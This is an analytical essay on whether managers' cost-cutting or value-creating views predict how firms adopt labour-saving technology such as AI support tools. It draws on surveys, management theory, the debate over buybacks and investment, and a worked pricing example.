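# Whether a cost-cutting or a value-creating view of management predicts how firms adopt labour-saving technology

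## What are the two views of management, and what would it mean for them to predict anything?

Labour-saving technology, such as looms, industrial robots and chatbots, lowers the hours of work needed for a unit of output. Firms that can buy the same machine at the same price often use it differently. One explanation is that some managers treat labour mainly as a cost to reduce, while others treat it as a means of making more or better products. Management theorists have drawn this distinction in several forms. If it matters in practice, knowing a manager's view should help an outsider predict which technologies a firm will buy, what it will use them for and what will happen to its workers.

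Suppose a call centre has 100 agents, each of whom handles 40 calls a day. A new software tool suggests answers while they talk, and each agent can now handle 50. One manager keeps the 80 agents needed for the old volume of 4,000 calls and dismisses the other 20. Another manager keeps all 100 and uses the capacity for 1,000 extra calls a day to open the lines on Sundays and ring back customers who gave up waiting.

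If output per worker rises by a share g and the volume of work by a share v, the firm needs (1 + v) / (1 + g) times as many workers as before. When g is 0.25, a manager who keeps the volume of work the same needs 80% of the old staff, while one who increases it by 25% needs all of them. Many firms are presumably somewhere in between.

One such tool is an AI assistant for customer-support agents. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) followed 5,172 agents during the assistant's staged introduction and found that it raised the number of issues an agent resolved per hour by 15 per cent on average. By the formula above, a firm with a steady flow of issues could then handle them with about 13 per cent fewer agent hours. The data did not cover wages or the firm's overall demand for labour, so it is unknown whether this firm cut hours.

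Both choices appear in a survey of 321 heads of customer service that the research firm Gartner (2025) ran in October 2025. Twenty per cent had cut agents because of AI, while 55 per cent had kept staffing stable and handled more customers. Eric Keller, a Gartner analyst, described the decision much as the example does. He said managers must choose whether to "simply do the same work at lower cost" or to move agents into roles that AI cannot fill and that customers value (Gartner, 2026).

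### The views and the technology

The cost-cutting view is that a manager raises profit chiefly by spending less, above all on labour. Acemoglu, He and le Maire (2025), in *Eclipse of Rent-Sharing*, describe managers who hold a strong form of this view and have come to see workers as "sources of costs to be reduced". The value-creation view is that a manager raises profit chiefly by making more, better or new products that customers will pay for. Both are beliefs about how to make money, so a manager with the value-creation view need not be the kinder employer, and may well work people harder. Most managers probably believe some of each, so the distinction depends on which belief guides their decision about a labour-saving tool.

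Automation is the use of technology to do tasks that workers did before. Augmentation is the use of technology to help workers do their tasks better or take on new ones. A cost-cutter can augment as well as automate, so the two terms do not correspond to the two views of management. Twenty people lose their jobs at the call centre even though the tool there augments. Agents still talk to the customers, just as the agents in the study by Brynjolfsson and colleagues remained responsible for each conversation and could ignore the software's suggestions.

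*Building pro-worker artificial intelligence* (Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson, 2026) uses an electrician's work to distinguish three kinds of technology. An electric cable stripper is "labor-augmenting" because it lets her do the same tasks faster. It may not help her, because as electricians get more done, the price of an installation can fall, and if it falls faster than output rises, their earnings fall too. A robot that lays the cable by itself is automation, which the authors expect to lower labour's share of value added in that trade, whatever happens to wages. Fibre-optic networks gave electricians new kinds of work, and the authors regard only this task-creating technology as unambiguously good for workers. In ordinary talk, "augmentation" covers both the cable stripper and the fibre optics, so a firm that says it uses AI to augment its staff could mean either.

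A firm's goal does not determine which technology it picks, either. The same paper describes a hypothetical airline that wants reliable, cheap maintenance and could buy any of three AI tools. One would let "any kid with a screwdriver" service the aircraft under the software's direction. Another would help trained mechanics diagnose harder faults. The third would train them to work on spacecraft. All three would help with inspection and repair, but the mechanics would end up with very different jobs and pay. If managers' views influence technology at all, a likely place is the choice among tools that would all serve the firm's goal.

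Some economists doubt that anyone can sort technologies this way. *The Turing Transformation* argues that it is hard to determine whether a given technology automates or augments, and that "one person's automation can be another's augmentation". Gans complained in *WTF is pro-worker AI* that after reading Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson he was not sure anyone knew what pro-worker AI was. This is a reasonable objection to labelling whole technologies, but a weaker one to labelling particular uses, because one can usually find out who did a task before the tool came and who or what does it now. In the call centre, for example, the software has automated the search for an answer and augmented the agent who gives it.

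### Four outcomes

"The manager's view predicts what the firm does" is really four claims, and any of them could be true while the others are false.

One is about adoption. Both managers in the example bought the tool, so a researcher who recorded only purchases would conclude that their views made no difference.

Another is about how managers use the tool. The manager who dismissed agents used it to provide the same service at lower cost, which economists call process use. The manager who opened on Sundays used it to offer something new or better, which is called product use.

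Employment, 80 agents against 100, is also hard to measure. Of the leaders Gartner surveyed in autumn 2025, 20 per cent said they had cut agents because of AI. In April 2026 Gartner reported, apparently from the same survey, that 63 per cent were shrinking their frontline staff by not replacing people who leave, and that 31 per cent had made or were planning layoffs in response to AI by early 2027. So the share of firms "cutting jobs" could be 20, 31 or 63 per cent, depending on the question. The share also depends on the date, because some firms rehire. *AI's effect on customer service headcount* (Gibson, 2026) reports a later Gartner survey of 275 leaders, in which 21 per cent had reduced agents because of AI, by an average of 16.7 per cent over 18 months, but 7 per cent of all the leaders had already rehired people after earlier cuts.

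The last outcome is how the firm divides the gains, and headcount is a poor measure of it. Suppose the manager who dismissed 20 agents gives the remaining 80 a 25 per cent raise. The wage bill is unchanged, and those 80 agents receive the whole saving. The manager who kept everyone might pay them nothing extra for the additional calls. Pay also moved separately from headcount in a study by Acemoglu, He and le Maire, who compared American companies whose new chief executive had a business degree with companies whose chief executive did not. Within five years, workers' earnings in the first group had fallen by 6 per cent relative to the second, but they detected no change in employment.

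### How researchers observe a view

Nobody can look inside a manager's head, so researchers use substitutes, of which four are common.

Training is the easiest to record. Acemoglu, He and le Maire class an American chief executive as a "business manager" if he or she has any degree from a business school. This measure has the advantage that the degree comes before the job, but it is imprecise, since many people with business degrees spend their careers building products. Boards also do not appoint chief executives at random. A company that needs to cut labour costs may look for someone with a business degree, in which case the need explains both the appointment and the cuts. Acemoglu and his co-authors raise this objection themselves, and part of their answer is to look at cases where the previous chief executive had retired or died, so that the timing of the change, at least, had little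 to do with the firm's troubles.

Stated motives are more direct evidence of a manager's view. The Richmond Fed's *How Might AI Change the Workplace* (2026) describes a survey in which finance chiefs rated possible reasons for investing in AI from 0 (not a motivation) to 4 (extremely important). Production efficiency and labour productivity ranked near the top, and reducing labour costs ranked lower. This doesn't establish that the finance chiefs hold the value-creation view, because both managers of the call centre would honestly give "labour productivity" a 4.

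Firms also have reason to be careful about how they explain job cuts. When Centrica, the owner of British Gas, announced that it was cutting 1,300 call-centre jobs, it attributed the decision to customers' move to digital channels and their preference for AI, according to Aletihad's *شركة تُلغي مئات الوظائف.. وتبرر* (2026). That may be true, but a company intent on saving wages would also prefer to give the public this explanation.

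Surveys have a further weakness when the same person reports both the motive and the expected result. Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce*, asked 734 financial executives in the same survey about their motives for investing in AI and the job changes they expected from it. An executive who has already decided to cut clerks will probably report wanting to save on labour and also forecast fewer clerks. A correlation between those answers would show that executives are consistent, but not that their beliefs led to a result.

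Ownership is recorded and usually precedes the decision to buy a technology. Owners who want cash paid out quickly might favour cost-cutters, but their wishes are only indirect evidence of what managers believe. A new owner also tends to bring other changes, such as debt, fresh capital and different executives. Investors choose their targets too, and if a fund buys a company because it looks overstaffed, any later job cuts may reflect the overstaffing rather than a view of management.

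Company texts are the remaining source. Acemoglu, He and le Maire searched the annual reports (10-Ks) that listed American companies file with the regulator, and found that business managers put more emphasis on shareholder value and leanness than their predecessors had. These reports cover thousands of firms over decades, but they are written for investors, often by lawyers and communications staff, and a report published after layoffs will naturally contain arguments for them.

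### The circularity problem

A fifth way to identify a manager's view is to infer it from what the manager does, but this can make the reasoning circular. Suppose a researcher labels the manager who dismissed 20 agents a cost-cutter and then reports that cost-cutters dismiss agents. That statement is true by definition, whatever managers believe. A guide to defining research concepts from Texas McCombs (2025), the business school of the University of Texas, gives another example of this error, which is defining a firm's performance as "how well a firm performs".

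Few researchers do anything so crude, but milder versions of it are hard to avoid. Bertrand and Schoar (2003), in *Managing with Style*, tracked top managers who moved between companies and estimated a "fixed effect" for each, meaning the part of a company's behaviour that seems to travel with the person. They found such effects in a wide range of decisions about investment, finance and organisation. This is better than labelling people by a single act, because the same manager has to leave a similar mark on different firms. But the researcher still infers style from the decisions, and Jarosiewicz and Ross (2023), in *Revisiting managerial "style"*, showed how misleading that can be. They first tried to repeat the original analysis and got generally weaker results. They then assigned managers to stints at firms at random, and these invented careers produced "styles" generally as strong as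 the real ones. The method must therefore be picking up something other than style, at least in part. Fee, Hadlock and Pierce (2011), in *Managers Who Lack Style*, studied the same question using changes of chief executive that the firm had not chosen.

Past behaviour can be evidence of a manager's view. If a manager closed two plants at a previous employer, that record exists before the call centre buys its software, so it could in principle predict what happens next. The reasoning is circular only when the layoffs used to identify the view are the same ones it is supposed to predict.

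### What a fair test needs

A fair test measures managers' views before the technology arrives and compares similar firms. Brynjolfsson and colleagues note that firms that adopt AI tend to be larger, younger and more productive than those that do not. Comparing adopters with all other firms would therefore confuse the effects of these differences with the effect of managers' views.

A manager's view must also add to what wages, demand and firm size already predict. Wages alone predict a good deal. *Automation and Rent Dissipation* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2025) uses American data from 1980 to 2016 to show that automation falls disproportionately on tasks that pay workers more than the market wage. Two managers with identical beliefs may therefore automate differently because one has more expensive staff. Demand matters too, since a call centre that gets more calls every year can keep its agents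 busy under either manager. Size also matters. In the survey by Baslandze and colleagues, firms with 500 or more workers expected AI to reduce their employment by 0.7 per cent in 2026, while smaller firms expected a slight increase.

One can write the requirement as an equation:

Y = a + b·V + c·W + d·D + e·S + error

Y is one of the four outcomes. V is the manager's view, W the wage, D the growth of demand and S the size of the firm, all measured before Y. The view has predictive value if b differs from zero and, more convincingly, if including V improves forecasts for firms not used in the estimation. The timing of W matters because cost-cutting managers may hold wages down. If they do, a wage measured after they take over already reflects some of their influence, and controlling for it would hide part of the view's effect.

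A chief executive's view of management might predict layoffs well without causing them. A union could still use the forecast to identify employers that are likely to cut jobs, but a board that wonders whether a different chief executive would have kept the call-centre agents needs evidence of cause, because the state of the business might explain both the view and the layoffs. The best such evidence would come from similar call centres where chance had decided who was in charge when the software arrived.

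## Which management theories draw this distinction, and do they mean the same thing?

Theorists disagree about this distinction more than their similar vocabulary suggests. Some classify firms by how they earn a profit, some by what they do with it, and some by what their managers think machines are for. A researcher who wants to record managers' views before a technology arrives therefore has to decide which of these to record.

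### Keeping the profit or paying it out

Lazonick and O'Sullivan (2000) argue in *Maximizing shareholder value* that large American companies moved from "retain-and-reinvest" to "downsize-and-distribute" in the 1980s and 1990s. Under retain-and-reinvest, companies tended to keep their earnings and their employees, and spent the earnings on equipment and the staff to run it. Under downsize-and-distribute, top managers cut the workforce and passed more of the earnings to shareholders by paying dividends and buying back shares.

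The fifty largest industrial companies employed 6.4 million people in 1969 and 5.2 million in 1991. Corporations paid out about 42 per cent of their profits as dividends in the 1970s and an average of over 49 per cent from 1980 to 1998, in addition to buybacks. General Electric, which Lazonick and O'Sullivan believe set the example for downsizing, spent 74 per cent of its operating cash on dividends and buybacks between 1994 and 1998.

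These figures are better evidence of the change than of its cause. Japanese carmakers and electronics firms were taking American companies' customers in the same period, and a firm that loses customers is likely to cut jobs whatever its managers believe. Lazonick and O'Sullivan accept that competition made the old approach harder, but argue that managers still had a choice and that stock options and pressure from the financial markets pushed them towards layoffs. The label "downsize-and-distribute" also includes the layoffs, so using it to predict them is circular in the way described earlier. The "distribute" half can be used without this circularity, because anyone can look up a company's payouts before it buys a machine.

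In Lazonick and O'Sullivan's history, American retain-and-reinvest firms mostly used technology to dispense with shop-floor skills rather than build them up, so that hourly workers could not control the conditions of work and pay. Japanese competitors did train production workers, which helped them win. The American workers still had good wages and steady jobs, because their employers dominated their markets and needed cooperation on the shop floor. Retain-and-reinvest therefore seems a better guide to how a firm treats its workers than to which machines it buys.

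Lazonick has since developed a general theory of the innovative firm. *Corporate Finance in the Theory of Innovative Enterprise* (Lazonick 2026) defines innovation as a product of higher quality and lower unit cost than the market had before. Higher quality can lower unit cost by increasing sales, which spreads fixed costs over more units. Suppose a company spends $10 million on training its staff and designing a better washing machine. If it sells 20,000 machines, that spending adds $500 to the cost of each, and a rival that spent nothing will undercut it. If the quality wins it 500,000 sales, the spending adds only $20. Trained employees are part of the fixed cost, so a company that dismisses them loses something it has paid for. Managers who follow this reasoning would readily buy labour-saving machines, as long as the machines help the firm to sell more. Because the theory treats lower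 cost and higher value as parts of the same strategy, a survey that asked managers to choose between them would misclassify anyone who agreed with Lazonick.

### Cheaper or better

In *Competitive Strategy* (1980), the Harvard strategy scholar Michael Porter distinguished cost leadership, which means having the lowest costs in the industry, from differentiation, which means offering something buyers will pay extra for. He treated them as alternatives, and warned that a firm that tried to do both risked getting "stuck in the middle". This is the closest of the theories to the distinction between a cost-cutting and a value-creating view of management, although Porter was describing firms' strategies, not individual managers' beliefs.

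In *Competitive Advantage* (1985), Porter worked out what his strategies imply for technology. A cost leader may improve a process so that it needs less labour, or redesign the product so that it is cheaper to make. A differentiator also buys process technology, but for tighter tolerances or faster delivery, so both might buy the same welding robot. Porter's theory leaves open what happens to the profit. He did list sustained capital investment among the things a cost leader needs, which is hard to reconcile with a cost-cutter that gives every spare dollar to shareholders.

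Michael Piore and Charles Sabel distinguished two systems of production in *The Second Industrial Divide* (1984). In mass production, semi-skilled workers use special-purpose machines to make standard goods. In flexible specialisation, skilled workers use general-purpose machines to make a changing assortment of goods, as in the small textile workshops of Prato in Italy. The theory predicts that a mass producer will buy a machine that does one thing very cheaply, while a flexible producer will prefer one that its workers can reprogram for the next order.

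The choice probably doesn't depend much on any one manager's view, though. Dedicated machines are profitable only if demand for the standard product is large and steady, and Piore and Sabel thought the unstable markets of the 1970s had made them a liability. Prato's workshops also relied on specialised neighbouring firms for other stages of the work. A manager in a town without such neighbours might be unable to practise flexible specialisation even if they admired it.

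### What managers think machines are for

For *In the Age of the Smart Machine* (1988), Shoshana Zuboff studied workplaces that were computerising, including pulp and paper mills. Operators who had judged the pulp by its look and feel now sat in control rooms and read numbers from screens. The computers automated much of the old work, but they also produced new data about the process, an effect Zuboff called "informating". Managers could keep the data to themselves and use the system to employ fewer, less skilled people, or they could teach operators to interpret the data and improve the process. Since both kinds of manager install the same system, her theory predicts how firms use the technology rather than whether they adopt it. It suggests that researchers should find out who sees the data and who may act on it.

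Zeynep Ton argued in *The Good Jobs Strategy* (2014) that low prices do not require bad jobs. Her examples were retailers such as Costco and the Spanish supermarket chain Mercadona, which paid well for their industry and still competed on price. She argued that they could afford this because they sold fewer products, standardised routine work while leaving other decisions to staff, trained people for several jobs, and scheduled more hours than they expected to need. Applied to technology, her argument suggests that such a chain would use a labour-saving tool to give employees more time for customers, whereas an understaffed chain would use it to cut hours again. However, Ton chose successful companies, and excellent management may be why they could afford both good pay and low prices, so her evidence doesn't show that a mediocre chain could raise wages and get the same result.

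In *Power and Progress* (2023), Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson write about "vision", meaning the beliefs of powerful people about what technology can do and whom it should serve. One of their examples is Ferdinand de Lesseps, who had built the Suez Canal without locks and insisted on doing the same in Panama, where thousands of workers died and the project collapsed. They think many technology leaders today are similarly fixed on machines that match human abilities, and neglect machines that make people more useful.

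Their economic argument depends on the difference between average and marginal productivity. An automated plant with one attendant has enormous output per worker, but its owner gains nothing by hiring another, so its high productivity creates no demand for labour. A vision in this sense is separate from a theory of profit. An executive who holds the value-creation view may still replace people, for example by automating a diagnosis because she believes the machine will give patients better care. A researcher who asked only about her attitude to costs would miss the belief that guided her.

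### The case for shareholders and for redesign

Critics of downsizing often trace it to Milton Friedman's 1970 essay in the *New York Times Magazine*, which argued that the social responsibility of business is to increase its profits. Friedman reasoned that executives work for the owners, so an executive who gives up profit for a social cause is in effect taxing the owners and spending the proceeds without having been elected. He required businesses to obey the law and ethical custom, and he had no objection to a company spending money on its town to attract good employees. Nothing in the essay favours a tool that helps electricians, such as a cable stripper, over a robot that replaces them. If a manager expects training electricians to earn more than replacing them, Friedman's doctrine obliges him to train them.

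Michael Jensen and William Meckling supplied the formal theory in 1976. A manager who owns the whole firm and spends $100,000 of its money on a nicer office is $100,000 poorer. If he owns 5 per cent, he loses only $5,000 and the other shareholders lose the rest, so he'll spend more freely. Jensen and Meckling used the term "agency costs" for the resulting waste, together with what shareholders spend on monitoring him and what he spends on reassuring them. In 1986 Jensen extended the argument to firms with more cash than good projects. He pointed out that the oil companies had spent their surplus on businesses they knew little about, as when Mobil bought the owner of the Montgomery Ward department stores. On this theory, a manager who retains and reinvests profits may be building an empire, and could buy impressive robots that never pay for themselves.

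This is a serious objection to treating reinvestment as good in itself. Lazonick's main answer is that shareholders are not the investors that agency theory assumes they are. Apple raised money from the public stock market only once, $97 million in 1980, and almost everyone who has owned its shares since then bought them from other shareholders. This is true, but it proves less than Lazonick wants. The 1980 investors put up the money partly because they could later sell their shares to someone who expected a payout. His stronger argument, in *Innovative Enterprise Solves the Agency Problem* (2017), is that agency theorists explain who should receive value but have no theory of how a firm creates it.

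Michael Hammer and James Champy argued for radical redesign in *Reengineering the Corporation* (1993). They thought companies wasted computers by using them to speed up bad procedures. Ford had more than 500 people paying its suppliers' bills in North America and hoped to cut that number by about 20 per cent through automation. Then its managers learned that Mazda, a much smaller company, did the job with five people. Ford abolished the invoice. Instead, a clerk at the loading dock checked each delivery against the order on a computer, which then issued payment, and the department shrank by 75 per cent.

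Their other well-known case, IBM Credit, ended differently. The company financed customers' purchases, and each application took six days to pass through a series of specialists, although the actual work took 90 minutes. IBM Credit gave each application to one generalist with a computer, which cut the time to four hours. It then handled a hundred times as many deals with slightly fewer people. Reengineering is usually remembered as a programme for layoffs, and many firms used it as one, but IBM Credit in effect acted like the second manager in the call-centre example. Hammer admitted in 1996 that he had paid too little attention to the human side.

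### Two questions and four kinds of firm

These authors answer two different questions. The first is whether profit comes from lower cost or higher value, and the second is whether it goes back into the firm or out to shareholders. Porter writes about the source of profit, and Friedman about the owners' claim to it. "Downsize-and-distribute" combines the two questions, since downsizing is a way to earn profit and distributing is a way to use it. Separating them gives four combinations, all of which exist.

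| | Reinvests the profit | Pays the profit out |
|---|---|---|
| **Earns it by lower cost** | Amazon, 2013–2016: no dividends or buybacks | Walmart, 2010–2019: payouts of 91% of net income |
| **Earns it by higher value** | Apple under Steve Jobs, 1997–2011: no dividends, buybacks below 1% of net income | Apple, 2013–2025: payouts of 110% of net income |

Amazon is an example of a low-cost firm that reinvests. It competed on price, paid its shareholders nothing, and raised its research spending from $4.6 billion in 2012 to $16.1 billion in 2016, as Lazonick reports. The example is imperfect because some of that money went into cloud computing, which is not a low-price retail business. The Walmart figure comes from Lazonick and Jacobson (2022), who added up dividends and buybacks at the largest repurchasers.

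Apple appears twice because it kept selling expensive, distinctive products while its policy on payouts reversed. Lazonick attributes the reversal to hedge-fund investors such as Carl Icahn, who demanded buybacks, and to directors who wanted to keep their jobs. Apple changed its policy without the mass layoffs that "downsize-and-distribute" implies. By 2022 Lazonick had added a third label, "dominate-and-distribute", which seems to fit Apple.

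General Electric's payouts to shareholders from 2010 to 2019 came to 314 per cent of its net income in Lazonick and Jacobson's table, more than three times Walmart's ratio. But the same table implies that GE earned only about $37 billion over the decade, so the ratio is high partly because profits were poor. A researcher who used it to measure managers' views would mistake poor profits for generosity to shareholders.

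None of the theorists worked out what all four combinations should do with labour-saving technology. The following predictions are inferences from their arguments.

| Type of firm | Adoption | Use | Employment | Gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low cost, reinvests | Early and on a large scale | Mostly process use | Fewer workers per unit, but possibly more in total | Mostly customers, through prices |
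| Low cost, pays out | Only tools that pay back fast | Process use | Falls unless demand is growing anyway | Mostly shareholders |
| High value, reinvests | Early, including unproven tools | Product use, and process use that raises quality | Steady or growing, above all for skilled staff | Customers and the workers whose skills the firm needs |
| High value, pays out | Tools that protect existing products | Product use, but fewer new products | Steady while the products sell | Shareholders and top executives |

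A simple contrast between good and bad managers doesn't fit the low-cost reinvestor, which should automate more than any other firm and may also hire the most people if lower prices attract enough customers. Amazon bought Kiva Systems, the maker of its warehouse robots, in 2012. According to its annual reports, it had 88,400 employees at the end of that year and 341,400 four years later. This shows that a firm can cut labour per parcel and hire at the same time, but not what the robots did to employment, because Amazon's sales were also growing very fast.

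The predictions for the high-value reinvestor are weaker than they look. Lazonick and O'Sullivan note that innovative American companies of the 1980s and 1990s concentrated their investment on highly educated staff, so such a firm could grow and still have little use for its production workers. Apple under Jobs kept its profits but outsourced its manufacturing to China. Most of the people who assembled its products worked for other companies, so replacing them with robots would not have changed Apple's employment figures.

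The last column is the least certain, because a firm pays wages before it has any profit to reinvest or pay out. Whether it shares its gains with workers is therefore a third question, which the table of firms leaves out. Ton's retailers, for example, belong in the low-cost row but pay well. A union could therefore predict rather little about next year's pay offer from a company's strategy and dividend policy alone.

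### Do buybacks starve investment?

The prediction that firms which pay out money to shareholders will adopt less labour-saving technology depends on a disputed claim that payouts leave too little money for investment. Most later writers repeat or attack the version of this claim in Lazonick's (2014) *Profits Without Prosperity*. He found that 449 large companies publicly listed from 2003 to 2012 spent 54 per cent of their net income, $2.4 trillion, on buybacks and another 37 per cent on dividends. He wrote that this left "very little for investments in productive capabilities or higher incomes for employees", a passage that Fried (2019), in *Buybacks, Capital Flows, and Investment*, quoted to open a talk against him.

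Lazonick proposes executive pay as the motive. According to his 2017 paper, the 500 best-paid American executives received an average of $32.6 million in 2015, 82 per cent of it from stock options and share awards. A buyback that raises the share price therefore also raises their pay.

Jesse Fried and Charles Wang, both of Harvard, replied that Lazonick had counted what companies paid to shareholders but not the new shares they issued. Their 2018 paper, *Are Buybacks Really Shortchanging Investment?*, reports that S&P 500 companies paid out $7 trillion from 2007 to 2016, or 96 per cent of net income. The companies also issued $3.3 trillion of new shares, so the net payout was about $3.7 trillion, or 50 per cent. Net income also understates what companies could invest, because they deduct research spending before calculating it. Once Fried and Wang added research back, net payouts came to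 41.5 per cent of net income plus research spending, which left the companies $5.2 trillion. Investment was near record levels, and the companies' cash holdings had risen from $2.8 trillion to $4.3 trillion.

They also argued that shareholders can put the money they receive into younger firms. Public companies outside the S&P 500 took in more from shareholders than they paid out in each of those years.

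Lazonick answered an earlier version of this argument in 2017. His best argument is that most of the cash from new shares came from employees who exercised stock options or joined share-purchase plans, and that some was raised by companies in distress. General Electric bought back $3.1 billion of its shares in the first nine months of 2008 at an average of $31.25 each, and in October had to sell $12 billion of new ones at $22.25. In neither case was an investor backing a new project. Fried and Wang can fairly reply that shares for employees are a form of pay, but this pay is erratic. By Lazonick's figures, the average Microsoft employee gained about $449,000 from options in 2000 and $80,000 in 2003.

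He pointed out that companies kept much of their cash abroad to avoid American tax. Cisco, which makes network equipment, had $59.8 billion abroad and $5.9 billion at home in 2016, and had apparently been borrowing to pay its shareholders. This is a good answer to the claim that the cash was available, but it also weakens his own case, because if Cisco could borrow for buybacks, it could presumably have borrowed to develop products. Its managers' choice of buybacks is evidence of their priorities more than of a shortage of funds.

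The two sides also disagree about where the money from buybacks goes. Lazonick accepts that some reaches venture capital, but says Fried and Wang have no solid evidence that start-ups depend on that money. In testimony to Congress, Palladino (2019) doubted that so few American companies could have ideas worth funding, and noted that buybacks at non-financial companies took more money out of the public markets than new share issues brought in. In *Regulating Stock Buybacks*, Palladino and Lazonick (2021) counted $6.3 trillion of buybacks in the 2010s and called for a ban on open-market purchases or, failing that, strict limits. Congress instead imposed a 1 per cent tax in 2022.

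Better evidence has come from countries that legalised buybacks at different times between 1985 and 2010, which let researchers compare firms before and after. In *Real effects of share repurchases legalization on corporate behaviors*, Wang, Yin and Yu (2021) found that companies which bought back shares cut their capital spending and research. Their share prices rose at first, but their growth, profitability and innovation were lower in the long run, which is close to what Lazonick had alleged.

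Elliot Tobin and Charles Wang then looked at all public companies in 17 such countries and found, in *Does Share Repurchase Legalization Really Harm Corporate Investments?* (2025), that investment rose by 8 to 10 per cent after legalisation. The two results are compatible. Only about 6.5 per cent of the companies bought back shares within two years, and Wang agrees, in ECGI's *The investment effects of legalizing share buybacks*, that these companies trimmed their capital spending. They were older and richer in cash, with fewer opportunities to grow. The increase came entirely from the other companies, which were younger and short of money, and began to rely more on shares and less on debt for funding.

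So Fried and Wang appear to be right about the economy and Lazonick about the firm that pays out, though that firm may have had little worth investing in anyway. Lazonick's point is the relevant one for predicting what technology a particular firm will adopt, because a company that starts buying back shares will probably spend less on new equipment, including the labour-saving kind. Its workers may gain little from the investment that happens elsewhere, since a welder laid off by an old manufacturer can't count on a job at the young software company that gets the money. It is also uncertain how much of the wider benefit applies to the United States. Tobin and Wang write in their Cato Institute summary that the rise in investment was at least twice as large in countries where firms had more trouble raising capital, and American firms have had less trouble than most.

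## Why would a manager's view matter if every firm wants profit?

Profit is revenue minus cost, so a dollar saved on wages raises it by as much as a dollar of extra revenue. A sceptic can argue from this that managers' views make no difference. If two managers both want the highest possible profit and face the same customers, wages and machines, they will do the same sums about a new tool, use it in the same way and employ the same number of people, even if one talks about lean operations and the other about innovation. In the equation for a fair test, b would then be zero.

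A sceptic can also explain why some firms use a technology to cut costs while others use it to make new products. *Does artificial intelligence kill employment growth* (Bughin, 2023) models firms that all maximise profit and divide their AI spending between automation and innovation. The division depends partly on how much competition rewards a better product. Bughin also used a 2017 survey in which 3,000 large companies gave their reasons for adopting AI. Saving labour made up 32 per cent of the reasons in health care and 20 per cent in telecommunications. Hospitals probably don't attract more cost-cutters than other industries do, so some of what looks like a view of management must come from the industry. But a difference between industries doesn't show whether two hospital managers would agree on why to adopt AI.

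The sceptic's argument holds only if managers know how many customers a lower price or a better product would attract, and if they act on differences in profit that may be small.

### Displacement and productivity

The task model, which economists widely use to study automation, leaves out the manager's view. In *Automation and New Tasks*, Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019) describe production as a range of tasks. To produce a shirt, for example, a firm has to design it, spin the yarn, weave and dye the cloth, keep accounts and sell the shirt. In the model, the firm gives each task to workers or machines, whichever costs less.

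Automation has two opposed effects on the demand for labour. Workers lose the automated task, which is the displacement effect. But the firm's costs also fall, so it can produce more, and it then needs more labour for the tasks that machines still can't do. This is the productivity effect. Acemoglu and Restrepo combine the two in an identity:

Wage bill = value added × labour share

In their model, automation always lowers the labour share of the industry that automates. Suppose an industry's value added is $100 million and workers receive 60 per cent of it, or $60 million. If automation lowers their share to 50 per cent, value added has to reach $120 million before workers as a group earn as much as they did before. Restrepo later surveyed the empirical research and concluded that the displacement effect had wide qualitative support.

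The productivity effect depends on how much the machine saves. If a worker does a task for $20 and a machine does it for $5, the firm can cut its price a lot and sell more. If the machine costs $19, the worker still loses the task, but the saving is too small to bring in many customers. Acemoglu and Restrepo call machines like the second "so-so technologies" and think they threaten jobs more than brilliant ones do. Their example was automated customer service, which they considered poor in quality. They wrote this before firms had chatbots built on language models, so the description may now better fit the phone menus and self-checkout tills that Acemoglu mentions in Robohub's *Study finds stronger links between automation and inequality*.

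If a worker costs $20, a firm that maximises profit will replace them with a machine that costs $19 as well as one that costs $5. Adopting a so-so technology, which replaces workers but saves little money, therefore doesn't prove that a manager has a cost-cutting view. But a manager who would rather keep the worker gives up only $1 by refusing the $19 machine, compared with $15 for the $5 machine. If managers' views affect adoption at all, they should do so most often with so-so technologies.

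New tasks can offset displacement. Acemoglu and Restrepo estimate that between 1947 and 1987 displacement lowered American labour demand by 0.48 per cent a year, while new tasks raised it by 0.47 per cent. Between 1987 and 2017 displacement rose to 0.70 per cent a year and the contribution of new tasks fell to 0.35 per cent. A turn to the cost-cutting view among managers in the 1980s, which Lazonick and O'Sullivan believe took place, could explain this pattern, but so could improvements in robots and software. The estimates are also residuals. Acemoglu and Restrepo attribute to automation or new tasks any change in an industry's labour share that the prices of labour and capital do not explain, so they could be counting the effect of weaker unions as automation.

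### A worked example

The following figures are an illustration, not data. A firm has no costs except labour, and each unit it makes costs 50. The price elasticity of demand, which is the percentage by which sales rise when the price falls by one per cent, is 2 at every price. If e is the elasticity, the price that maximises profit is:

Best price = unit cost × e / (e − 1)

If unit cost is 50 and the elasticity of demand is 2, the most profitable price is 100. The firm sells 1,000 units at that price and makes a profit of 50,000. It then gets a free tool that cuts the labour in each unit by a fifth, which lowers unit cost to 40.

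A cost-cutter sees the tool as a way to make the same 1,000 units with fewer people, so he keeps the price at 100 and dismisses a fifth of the workforce. Profit rises to 60,000. Another manager looks for new customers and lowers the price to 80, the most profitable price at the new cost. Sales rise to 1,562.5 units and profit to 62,500, and she needs 25 per cent more labour than before the tool was introduced.

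| | Price | Units sold | Profit | Labour, as a share of the original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Elasticity 2:** before the tool | 100 | 1,000 | 50,000 | 100% |
| Cost-cutter holds output | 100 | 1,000 | 60,000 | 80% |
| Other manager sets the best price | 80 | 1,562.5 | 62,500 | 125% |
| **Elasticity 4:** before the tool | 66.67 | 1,000 | 16,667 | 100% |
| Cost-cutter holds output | 66.67 | 1,000 | 26,667 | 80% |
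| Other manager sets the best price | 53.33 | 2,441 | 32,552 | 195% |

When the elasticity is 2, the cost-cutter forgoes 2,500 of a possible 62,500 in profit, or 4 per cent. The difference in employment is 45 per cent of the original workforce. His board would have trouble noticing the mistake, especially since profit has just risen by a fifth.

The loss is small because profit changes little when the price is near its best level. At a price of 90, the firm would lose only about 1 per cent of its profit and employ almost exactly as many people as before the tool arrived. George Akerlof and Janet Yellen used this property in 1985 to explain recessions. They argued that firms slow to change their prices and wages lose very little themselves, but together can cause large swings in output and employment.

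The sceptic has a stronger case when the elasticity is 4. The firm's first price is then 66.67, because customers would leave if it charged much more. A cost-cutter who keeps output the same after getting the tool forgoes about 18 per cent of the possible profit, which owners are more likely to notice. Demand tends to be this elastic where customers can easily buy from someone else, so managers' views can matter most where competition is weak. Whether competition actually drives cost-cutters out is a separate question.

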